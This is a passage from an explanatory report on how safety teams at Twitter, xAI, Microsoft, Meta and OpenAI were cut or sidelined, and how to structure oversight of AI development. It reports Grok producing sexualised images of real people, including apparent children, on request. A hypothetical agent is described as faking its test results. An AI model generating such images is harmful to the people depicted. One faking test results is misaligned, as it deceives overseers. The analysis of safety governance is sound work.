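Musk completed the purchase at the end of October 2022. On 4 November, Twitter laid off about half its workforce, roughly 3,700 people. Chowdhury posted a screenshot suggesting that the company had already locked her out of her email, and Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs. One of them, Kristian Lum, wrote that Twitter had dismissed the whole team "minus one".

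According to The Quint, Musk defended the layoffs by writing that there was "no choice" when Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. That comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022), in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs*, reported that staff learned by email on a Thursday that they would find out on Friday whether they still had jobs. At least one lawsuit alleged that Twitter had broken federal law by not giving employees enough notice.

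The losses can explain why Twitter dismissed so many people, but not why it dismissed nearly everyone on this team. If Twitter had picked half its staff at random, a team of ten would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of losing nine or more. Companies short of cash tend instead to cut whole functions, starting with those that bring in no revenue. Twitter also dismissed its entire human rights team.

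Chowdhury suspected that ideology played a part. In comments quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she said her team had been "rightfully worried" about the new leadership, because some people saw ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. This is a former director's interpretation, and Musk did not give ideology as a reason. We cannot tell from the November 2022 evidence alone whether he disliked the team's work or thought Twitter could not afford it. His later record at xAI, which had more money, is more informative.

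### xAI: a small team and a divided account

Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. In March 2025 it merged with Twitter, by then called X, where users could already talk to xAI's chatbot, Grok. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They drew on internal documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees. The safety team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior people shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour.

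In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run. Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report. The safety team published more later that year. When its leader, Norman Mu, left the company, he credited the team with xAI's first official risk management framework and its first model cards, which are short reports on a model's testing and behaviour. The team had only two or three people, and this work left them little time for anything else.

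According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety. Objections from the safety staff therefore went to an executive who was also responsible for making Grok more capable. OpenAI had a similar arrangement after July 2026.

A former engineer, Devin Kim, says this arrangement failed badly. Kim joined in 2024, rose to a leadership position within months and, by his account, pressed for safeguards on Grok. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its new parent company, SpaceX, for wrongful dismissal. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that his lawsuit claims Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba flouted those instructions and fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on safety. In October 2026 Kim told the New York City Council he had warned that Grok could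 help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

No court has tested these claims. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit. A SpaceX manager told the council that she did not know about Kim's dismissal, but the council's speaker later said she believed the manager was lying (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a financial interest in the case.

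Kim's version counts against the view that Musk simply opposed safety work, but other former employees blame Musk directly. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report by Gold, quotes a source who said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok and had pushed back against guardrails. Perhaps Musk wanted xAI to test for weapons and objected mainly to limits on sexual and political material. Kim's lawyers may also have found it useful to present their client as carrying out the owner's wishes.

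### The images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could tag Grok under a photograph and tell it to put the person in a bikini or less, and that it would reply publicly. Adult performers seem to have started the trend by asking for pictures of themselves, but others soon asked for similar pictures of women who had not agreed to it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 images from an overlapping period. Just over half of the images that showed people had them in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing, and about 2 per cent of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The groups counted different things, so their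 figures aren't directly comparable, but both found that the problem went far beyond a few isolated images.

A few weeks earlier, three people responsible for Grok's safety had announced that they were leaving: Mu; Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; and Alex Chen, who led training on the model's personality and behaviour. The longer sequence of events weakens the case that the safeguards collapsed because they left.

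| When | Safety staff | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2025 | The AI safety team has two or three people | Users already ask Grok to undress people; xAI relaxes its rules for staff who label sexual material |
| September 2025 | xAI dismisses Kim | |
| November 2025 | The Information reports that X has laid off half of an engineering team that partly handled trust and safety | Staff at X worry that the image tool could spread illegal pictures |
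| December 2025 | Stark, Mu and Chen announce their departures early in the month | xAI builds its image-editing tools into X; the wave begins late in the month |
| January 2026 | xAI starts to recruit more safety staff | Regulators investigate; X and xAI add restrictions |
| February 2026 | Ba leaves | |

One worker on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June a post about the problem drew more than 27 million views. Stark, Mu and Chen still worked at xAI then, but their presence had not stopped it. The most important change in December was probably the decision to offer the editing tools to everyone with an X account.

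The departures may still have made things worse. With three senior people gone, fewer people were left to oppose the launch or organise fixes over the holidays. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities, but struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. Their own filters helped little because they mainly matched pictures against a database of known illegal material, which would not include an image Grok had just made.

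The reasons the three left are not public. One of Gold's sources said that around the same time, Musk held a meeting with staff from several teams at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. If the source is right, pressure from Musk could have both driven safety staff out and led to the images by keeping the restrictions loose.

Suitable guardrails existed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan a picture for children and make the model more cautious if the scan finds any. This slows the response, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. xAI also had a commercial reason not to hurry. Grok's average daily downloads rose by 72 per cent in the first 19 days of January from the same period in December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app charts.

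Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company would immediately fix any failure that users caused by manipulating prompts. His remark doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which includes images of clothed children. X and xAI limited image generation to paying users, then announced a block on pictures of real people in revealing clothes wherever such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the Grok app afterwards.

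### "Everyone's job"

SpaceX acquired xAI in early February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Ba and another co-founder, Tony Wu, left about a week later. Musk said the company had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and that this had required parting with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

On 13 February, the technology site The Verge published a different explanation from two former employees in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and that the company had let the safety team go and now had almost no safety review beyond basic filters for things like child abuse material. The other said that engineers sent changes straight to users, for a long time with no human review, and that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged" because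 he equated safety with censorship. xAI made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

Both sources were anonymous and had already left, one of them before the reorganisation. Their account also differs slightly from the public announcements by Stark, Mu and Chen, who said they were leaving but did not say they had been dismissed. Musk provided better evidence by posting the new organisation chart. It divided xAI into four areas (the main Grok model, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate the work of entire companies) and showed no safety team. The chart may have left out a small group, and xAI was recruiting safety staff at about this time, so "dead" may have been too strong. But no safety lead appeared among the heads of the four areas.

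Musk replied that safety is everyone's job and that separate safety departments are "fake", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He didn't claim that the chart had left anything out. MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange and a poor source for xAI's affairs, but the reply it reports matches the chart. Montgomery had told his team at Microsoft something similar, but he was sending trained specialists to work in the product groups. If xAI had no specialists left to send, its engineers had to look after safety as well as build Grok, and according to the second source they were expected to build it fast.

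It is unclear how Ba's departure affected safety at xAI. Ba was formally the executive in charge of safety but, if Kim's lawsuit is accurate, was also the main obstacle to it. On leaving, Ba thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team. Electrek (2026) linked the resignation to reported tensions over demands for better model performance.

Musk announced in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, left at the same time. By the end of the month all 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left, so anyone rebuilding xAI's safety work would have to do it without most of the company's early leaders.

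There are some signs of rebuilding. After the scandal, xAI advertised for engineers to develop models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and for a manager to deal with the police. xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, a since-closed advertisement for a job in Bastrop, Texas, warned applicants that they might see violent threats and pornography. These jobs are mostly in product safety and moderation, so they would help with another wave of sexual images but do little to replace the people who tested whether Grok could help with weapons. In September 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described as safety improvements. We can't tell from these improvements who is responsible for the model's safeguards, or whether that person could stop the next release.

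On 1 December 2026 MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state was suing Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual Grok images of real children living there. The state alleges that the companies ignored warnings from their own staff. If the case goes to trial, it may produce the documents needed to establish who gave those warnings and to whom.

### Money, absorption and hostility

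The table compares the companies on the six points from the start of the report. For Meta, it covers the Responsible AI team.

| | Microsoft | Meta | Twitter | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | About 30, then 7, then none | Some laid off, the rest reassigned | All but one dismissed | Two or three in 2025; three senior people left that December |
| Compute and budget | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
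| Reporting line afterwards | Managers of product teams, for those who moved | Heads of generative AI and infrastructure | None | Unclear since Ba left |
| Access to unreleased models | Tested an image tool before launch | Probably better for those who joined generative AI | Work on hold before the sale | Little review before release, by former employees' accounts |
| Release authority | Advice only | Not public | None known | Many decisions made in a group chat with Musk |
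| Freedom to publish | Published its design toolkit; the critical memo stayed internal until it leaked | Not public | Lost before the sale | No safety report with Grok 4; model cards later |
| Company's stated reason | Product teams would do more of the work | Members would support responsible AI across the company | Losses of over $4 million a day | Faster execution; safety is everyone's job |

Cost cutting is the most convincing explanation at Twitter, which had large losses and laid off half of its employees. It also fits Meta's risk reviewers, whose work the company had handed to cheaper software. It fits xAI badly, because SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion in the merger and ten more safety researchers would not have visibly changed its spending. Even at Twitter, a lack of money explains the size of the layoffs better than it explains why they included this team.

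Microsoft in October 2022 and Meta in November 2023 reorganised their safety teams mainly to absorb them into product work. Both companies were rushing to release generative AI, and both said the specialists would carry on inside product groups. Researchers can later check this claim by asking who does the work, how much time they have for it and whether anyone listens to them. Microsoft has at least published the number of its reviews. Meta's former Responsible AI staff are much harder to trace, and its later changes to app reviews gave product teams more of the decisions. Neither company appears to have objected to its specialists' aims, but both wanted products sooner than the specialists' methods allowed.

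Musk's hostility seems to best explain why xAI's safety staff could do so little about sexual content, because sources who spoke to CNN, The Verge and The Washington Post independently described his dislike of restrictions. The evidence that he also obstructed tests for weapons and other extreme dangers is weaker, since Kim's lawsuit blames Ba and says Musk wanted the tests. At Twitter, the same motive is plausible but unproven.

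What might bring a team back also depends on why the company removed it. A company that cut its team to save money can rehire when its finances recover, and one that absorbed its specialists into other teams can regroup them if its products go wrong. An owner who thinks the work is pointless or harmful has no such reason to rebuild the team. Even so, xAI began hiring safety staff in January 2026, after regulators on two continents had started asking about the images.

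## How does safety work lose ground when nobody decides against it?

Twitter's losses and Musk's dislike of restrictions were at least reasons that somebody could argue with, but safety work can also shrink without anybody deciding to shrink it. A product manager brings a launch forward, a director reorganises two teams, and a vice-president who valued the work takes another job. All of them may believe that safety matters, yet the safety team ends the year with less time and fewer allies.

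### Asking the people who do the work

Most of the evidence on this comes from interviews with staff. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies with headquarters or large offices in California. Most were "ethics owners", people whose job includes getting the rest of the company to consider the harm its products might do. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on the study, later ran the Twitter team that lost almost all its members.

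*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) paid the most attention to reorganisations. The researchers contacted more than 150 people but interviewed only 25, because many of the others had signed non-disclosure agreements or had been warned off by company lawyers. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning and had no special interest in ethics, so their interviews gave some idea of how other employees saw the ethics staff.

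People who feel ignored may be keener to talk than people who are content, so none of these samples is representative. But the complaint is very common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that more than 120 mentioned responsible AI getting lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so they had no obvious reason to make the industry look bad. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff experience than of what happened to the products.

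These studies mostly concern fairness, privacy and misuse, and less research covers staff who work with the most powerful models. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a government-commissioned report that found significant worries among workers at leading AI companies. Researchers at such companies who were interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described strong commercial incentives and a push for rapid progress, but one was impressed by how openly the company's leaders discussed the dangers of self-improving AI. This suggests that safety can lose ground at a company even when its leaders worry about it.

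### The launch date comes first

Testing usually comes near the end of a project, so it loses time when earlier work runs late. If a plan allows nine weeks for building a model and three for testing it, and the building takes two weeks longer than expected, managers who keep to the launch date leave one week for testing without ever deciding to cut it.

Ali and colleagues found that company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. One former employee of a large technology firm said that product teams were friendly but would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics staff had better experiences when teams consulted them during design, but teams often came to them only after training the model, when changes were expensive.

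*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports similar accounts from interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven said that red teaming started after the software had been built. A serious fault found that late could mean rebuilding the system. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defending engineers win because this would save a lot of trouble later. Several interviewees were university researchers or worked for outside testing firms, so their experience may not apply to the big American laboratories.

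The best-known case of shortened testing is at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. Outside testers had the same short deadlines, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. All four articles repeat the Financial Times's reporting.

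When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The framework's rules cover what to test for, so they do little to address a complaint about how many days testers get.

GPT-4 is a rather harsh comparison, however, because it was a large step beyond its predecessor. A company can test a smaller update faster, especially if it has automated some of the tests. Short deadlines also began before 2025. In 2024, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week, according to Washington Post sources cited by Futurism. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", and an anonymous member of the Preparedness team thought there had been enough time. A week may have been enough if the tests were ready and nothing unexpected turned up, but it is much less likely to be enough when a strange result calls for a new test.

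Later evidence, such as Mark Chen's July 2026 memo on the shorter gaps between OpenAI's releases, is about the general pace, not the number of days. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who believed the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

Companies can also delay launches to give safety work more time. Six days after Mills's article, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company that waits may lose customers to competitors. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according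 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They were asking governments to act because they doubted that any one company could solve this problem alone.

### Twelve people and twelve launches

Testing time per project can also shrink when every project runs on schedule, because there are more projects. Suppose a safety team has 12 members who each work 48 weeks a year, for a total of 576 person-weeks. If the company launches four models or major products a year, the team can spend 144 person-weeks on each. If business goes well and the company starts launching 12 a year, a team of the same size can spend only 48 person-weeks on each.

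| | Before | After, same staff | After, six people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Launches a year | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Person-weeks a year | 576 | 576 | 864 |
| Person-weeks per launch | 144 | 48 | 72 |
| Set-up, meetings and the written report | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Left for finding and investigating problems | 124 | 28 | 52 |

With the same staff, the time per launch falls by two-thirds, say from 144 person-weeks to 48. The time left for looking for problems falls further, because some of the work takes as long for a small launch as for a big one. If that fixed work takes 20 person-weeks, the time left drops from 124 person-weeks to 28, or by 77 per cent.

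The company would not mention any of this in an announcement. The team has the same members, manager and budget as before, and each extra launch was a separate decision by somebody in another department. In the last column, the company has hired six people and can truthfully say that it has increased its safety staff by half, but the team has less than half as much time as before to look for problems in each launch.

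The example is a little unfair to the company, since eight of the 12 launches might be minor updates. If each of those needs only 24 person-weeks, they take up 192 and leave 384 for the four big launches, or 96 each. That is still a third less than before. Better tools could make up the difference, but the team would have to find time to build them.

A team in this position will probably get through its first few launches without a disaster, which will make the shorter tests look adequate. If it did well enough with 48 person-weeks last time, it will find it hard to argue that it needs 144. Metcalf and colleagues compare the technology industry with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly but gradually came to accept warning signs as normal.

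### Harm that never happens

Technology companies often steer by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Each team has targets that feed into these metrics, and staff earn promotion by meeting them. Preventing harm seldom raises these numbers. If a safety researcher delays a launch by two weeks to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, the company's figures show the delay but not the harm it prevented.

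One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had the job of finding evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature of its platform alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Another interviewee had been told early on that everything would change if the chief executive ever made ethics or fairness one of the North Star metrics.

Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also lacked a measure of what their work achieved. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards, which is often true but hard to prove for a problem that never occurred. Others thought a misleading metric was worse than none. Successes are also hard to see from outside the company because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch.

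Companies can include safety in their targets to some extent. Deng and colleagues found recent studies in which good documentation counted towards staff performance goals. This rewards work that used to depend on goodwill, but it measures paperwork rather than harm avoided. Google's and Microsoft's counts of product reviews have the same weakness.

Dangerous-capability evaluations have an advantage over fairness tests. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. A safety framework with thresholds gives a clear answer for some dangers, so a test result can count against a launch even though nobody has been hurt.

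### Responsibility without release authority

Safety staff who cannot stop a launch have to persuade the people who can. In the companies Ali and colleagues studied, those were usually product managers, who also controlled time and money. A safety worker who wanted to replace a biased dataset might have to ask for the product's own budget to cover it. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to back the ethics team against somebody's launch.

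Persuasion takes time and uses up goodwill. One interviewee described having to contact engineers often enough to get the work done, but not so often as to annoy them. Staff in this position have to choose which disagreements to pursue. They tended to work closely with the teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not. This could leave the least careful teams with the least scrutiny.

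There is some sign of this in the study. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers can't ask for help from a team they don't know exists.

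The lack of authority also wears people down. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left before anything had happened to him, because he expected to notice a serious problem just before a launch and have no power to stop the launch and no protection if he spoke up.

### Contacts lost in a reorganisation

Staff who work by persuasion need to know whom to persuade. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees made a point of finding out who on each product team had the most influence and having that person in the room when he presented his results. Learning this about a dozen teams can take months, and nobody writes it down.

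A reorganisation can make much of what a safety team knows about whom to ask for help useless in a day. An engineer who used to help may now work on something else, and the new manager may have different targets and never have heard of the safety team. This can happen even if the safety team itself doesn't change, because its contacts were in the product teams. Meta's split of its AI organisation in May 2025 cut no jobs, but anyone who depended on contacts in the old teams may have had to find new ones.

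Frequent reorganisations are part of the industry's culture. An intern told Ali and colleagues that he had had three bosses in three months and couldn't get the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating earlier projects. He thought managers treated the organisation chart like a website, trying small changes to see whether the numbers improved. Several others also complained of reorganisations, but the study gives less detail on this than on launches or metrics, and it does not compare companies that reorganise often with those that seldom do.

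A reorganisation can also help a safety team, for instance by removing a manager who had blocked it for years. But a team that depends on friendly contacts has more to lose than one with formal rights, such as a mandatory review before each launch, because those rights remain when managers change.

### Dependence on one sponsor

A safety team's most valuable contact is usually a senior executive. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said their own seniority was the reason people listened to their concerns. Junior staff need someone senior to back them, as Ilya Sutskever did for the Superalignment team.

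A good sponsor can make a team less secure in the long run. While the sponsor is there, the team gets what it needs through private conversations, so it has no reason to press for a written rule. When the sponsor leaves, the successor can truthfully say that the company never promised anything. The successor may simply be busy with something else rather than hostile to the team.

A sponsor's influence has limits. Superalignment was apparently short of compute even while Sutskever sat on the board. Still, a team with two or three supporters in different parts of the company is better placed than one with a single supporter, because the supporters are unlikely to all leave in the same month.

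Where a team sits in the company affects who sponsors it. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees often disagreed about whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive or to someone who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. The technical executive knows more about the models, but the lawyer worries more about what could go wrong.

### Departures that take knowledge with them

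The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had been with their organisations for more than five years on average. Some had left by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews. The study doesn't give their reasons, though a few interviewees had talked about stress. Deng and colleagues found that understaffing was a common cause of burnout, and that some people avoided responsible AI because other work came with more resources.

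When people leave, the team loses time as well as knowledge. If three of the 12 people in the example leave, and replacing each of them and training the newcomer takes 24 weeks, the team loses 72 person-weeks. With 12 launches a year, that cuts the time available for each launch from 48 person-weeks to 42. The remaining nine have to take on the extra work, which gives them another reason to leave.

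Any newcomer, like a new head of Preparedness, inherits the written reports but not the doubts behind them. Inexperience is a particular handicap in red teaming, where testers have to stand up to the people who built the system. More than half of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had been doing the work for under a year. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole red team was part-time interns.

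Better records are a partial remedy. Deng and colleagues describe companies that now keep internal databases of failures and user complaints, so that at least the known problems stay on record after the people who found them leave.

### Is safety different from other support work?

Accessibility, technical writing and software testing teams have most of these problems too. They get only the last few days before a launch, lose their contacts in reorganisations and lose support when a friendly vice-president leaves. A safety team running short of time is therefore not good evidence that its company is hostile to safety.

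Legal and security teams are better protected than safety teams. Metcalf and colleagues note that ethics owners, unlike their legal and security colleagues, had no established practices or measures to guide them and no clear outside rules to point to. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees saw the formal checks for privacy and security as a model. The law seems to have helped privacy. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank concerns. Privacy came first in all four, and Deng and colleagues connect this with existing privacy laws. Even so, privacy and security depend partly on enthusiasts inside the product teams.

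The problem with metrics is harder to solve for safety than for most support work. A security team's successes are also hard to see, but break-ins are common enough to show a company what happens when it neglects security. The worst dangers of AI may not occur for years and then occur once. They may also harm people outside the company, whereas a lost lawsuit costs the company itself money. A company that learns only from its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on safety, even if its managers sincerely care about it.

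Regulation can change that calculation, but only if the company expects the regulator to notice. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, rather than the least, because regulators would then probably leave it alone.

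## Should safety staff work apart from the people who build the models?

Safety staff who work alongside the model builders hear about changes early, but they also have to work to the builders' deadlines. Staff in a separate team can object more freely but are more likely to hear about changes too late. Companies have tried both. Google praised working close to the models when it moved responsibility staff in 2024, and working close to other responsibility staff when it moved a team in 2026. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. NASA and Boeing have faced this choice for much longer, and their accidents suggest that where safety staff sit matters less than who pays them, who promotes them and who has to answer their objections.

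### The case for sitting with the builders

Suppose a company starts training an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. In the second week, a safety researcher on the project suggests keeping the agent off the internet and logging every command, and two engineers set this up in two days. At another company, a separate safety team first sees a similar agent in week 20, finds that it sometimes fakes its test results, and asks the builders to retrain it. Retraining could take months, and the launch is three weeks away. The researcher on the first project needs no special authority, because nobody has yet built anything that the suggestion would undo.

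Embedded staff also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which data the builders added last month or which strange result they decided to ignore. They can try half-trained versions of the model without asking for access each time.

Embedding safety researchers in the teams that build the models also makes their warnings harder to ignore. A separate team's report may go unread, but an embedded researcher can often fix the fault or speak directly to the engineer who can.

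Opponents of embedding accept much of this but reply that the builders also influence the researcher. An embedded researcher wants the project to succeed, gets a performance review from its manager, and after a year may share the builders' view of which risks are worth a delay. Cancelling a launch is a much greater sacrifice for the project than logging every command, and the researcher has to recommend cancellation to the person who decides on their promotion. A company can also reduce the disadvantages of a separate team by guaranteeing it early access in company rules and requiring project heads to answer each safety report in writing.

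### The case for a separate team

A separate safety team with its own budget has no launch deadlines to meet. Its members may own shares in the company, so they are hardly neutral, but they don't get worse performance reviews when a model comes out a month late.

The team can also examine all the company's models and combine findings about different dangers, as OpenAI's head of preparedness used to do.

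A separate team also has a head who can take personal responsibility for a judgement about the whole model. If six embedded specialists each approve their own part, none of them has judged the whole, and after an accident each can truthfully say that somebody else decided to release the model.

Separation also has drawbacks. Builders may tell a separate team less if they expect it to cause trouble, and the team relies on their reports for its overall view of the dangers. A chief executive can overrule a single named head, replace them or leave the post empty, as OpenAI has done with Preparedness. Engineers may even become careless if having a separate department leads them to think of safety as somebody else's job. Elon Musk's remark that safety is everyone's job is therefore a good reason to give engineers safety duties, but it leaves open who checks whether they have carried them out.

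Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish making a model safer from deciding whether it is safe enough. Making it safer takes technical knowledge, early access and the builders' goodwill, which favours embedding safety staff with the builders. But whoever decides whether it is safe enough should lose nothing by saying no, and that favours keeping them separate.

### Three lines of defence

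Banks and many other large companies already divide the work in roughly this way, under a model called the three lines of defence. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) notes in a footnote that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, described the model in a 2013 paper and updated it in 2020. The first line is the people who take risks in their work and must manage those risks themselves. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else does what the company says they do, and reports to the board. In a bank, a trader buys risky bonds, a risk department limits how many the trader may hold, and an auditor later checks whether the department enforced the limit.

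In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, suggested how AI companies could use the three-lines model. He argued that it could expose gaps where each team assumes another is covering a risk. It could also help a board supervise executives, because the board would no longer depend on them for all its information.

The head of research belongs to the first line, because the training runs that create the risk are research projects. Safety staff who build safeguards or retrain models also do first-line work, so they lose little by reporting to the head of research. Staff who judge whether a model is too dangerous do second-line work. If they report to the same executive, they can challenge an engineer's decision but will find it much harder to challenge the person who sets their budget.

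| Line | Who does it at an AI company | If the safety team reports to the head of research |
|---|---|---|
| First: takes the risk | Researchers, engineers and product managers | Present |
| Second: oversees the risk | Staff who test for dangers and judge the safeguards | Present, but with a first-line boss |
| Third: audits both | Internal auditors who report to the board | Missing, unless the company sets it up separately |

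The auditors' 2020 version of the model lets a company combine first-line and second-line work, and requires independence only for internal audit. By that standard, a company may put safety under research, but it then needs internal auditors even more. A safety committee of the board isn't enough on its own, because the auditors would report to it, and without them it mostly knows what the executives tell it. Financial auditors aren't enough either if they check only the accounts and not whether a dangerous-capability evaluation took place.

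Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and take reports from whistleblowers. He also lists drawbacks. Auditors slow things down, senior managers can win them over, and their value depends on whether they can recognise bad practices. The last drawback may be the hardest to overcome at an AI company. Anyone can confirm that a test took place, but only a few specialists can tell whether it was a good test, and most of them work for the teams under audit or for competitors.

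The popularity of the three-lines model is not strong evidence that it works. Many banks had three lines before the financial crisis of 2008, and some of them still took risks that ruined them. Schuett cites a paper on financial institutions in which Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line of outside auditors and supervisors. But the model is useful for asking what a company has lost when it reorganises.

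### NASA's safety staff and Boeing's engineers

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing to check for damage, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. In August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

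NASA had a safety office at its headquarters, but it mainly set policy and did not command the safety staff who worked on the shuttle. Those staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. Safety representatives attended the important meetings during Columbia's last flight, but the accident investigation board found that they went along with the analysis of the foam strike instead of questioning it. They were badly placed to argue because the programme's staff almost always had more information and more capacity to analyse it. Worried engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

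The board recommended that headquarters directly command and separately fund the shuttle's safety staff. It also wanted an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. These recommendations support separation, at least in funding and command. But the board's account of the meetings also gives advocates of separation reason for caution, because safety staff who know less than the builders will lose most arguments whether or not they work separately.

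Boeing's engineers had the technical knowledge that NASA's safety staff lacked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some employees of manufacturers check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

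Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had tried a similar fault in a simulator in 2012. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency.

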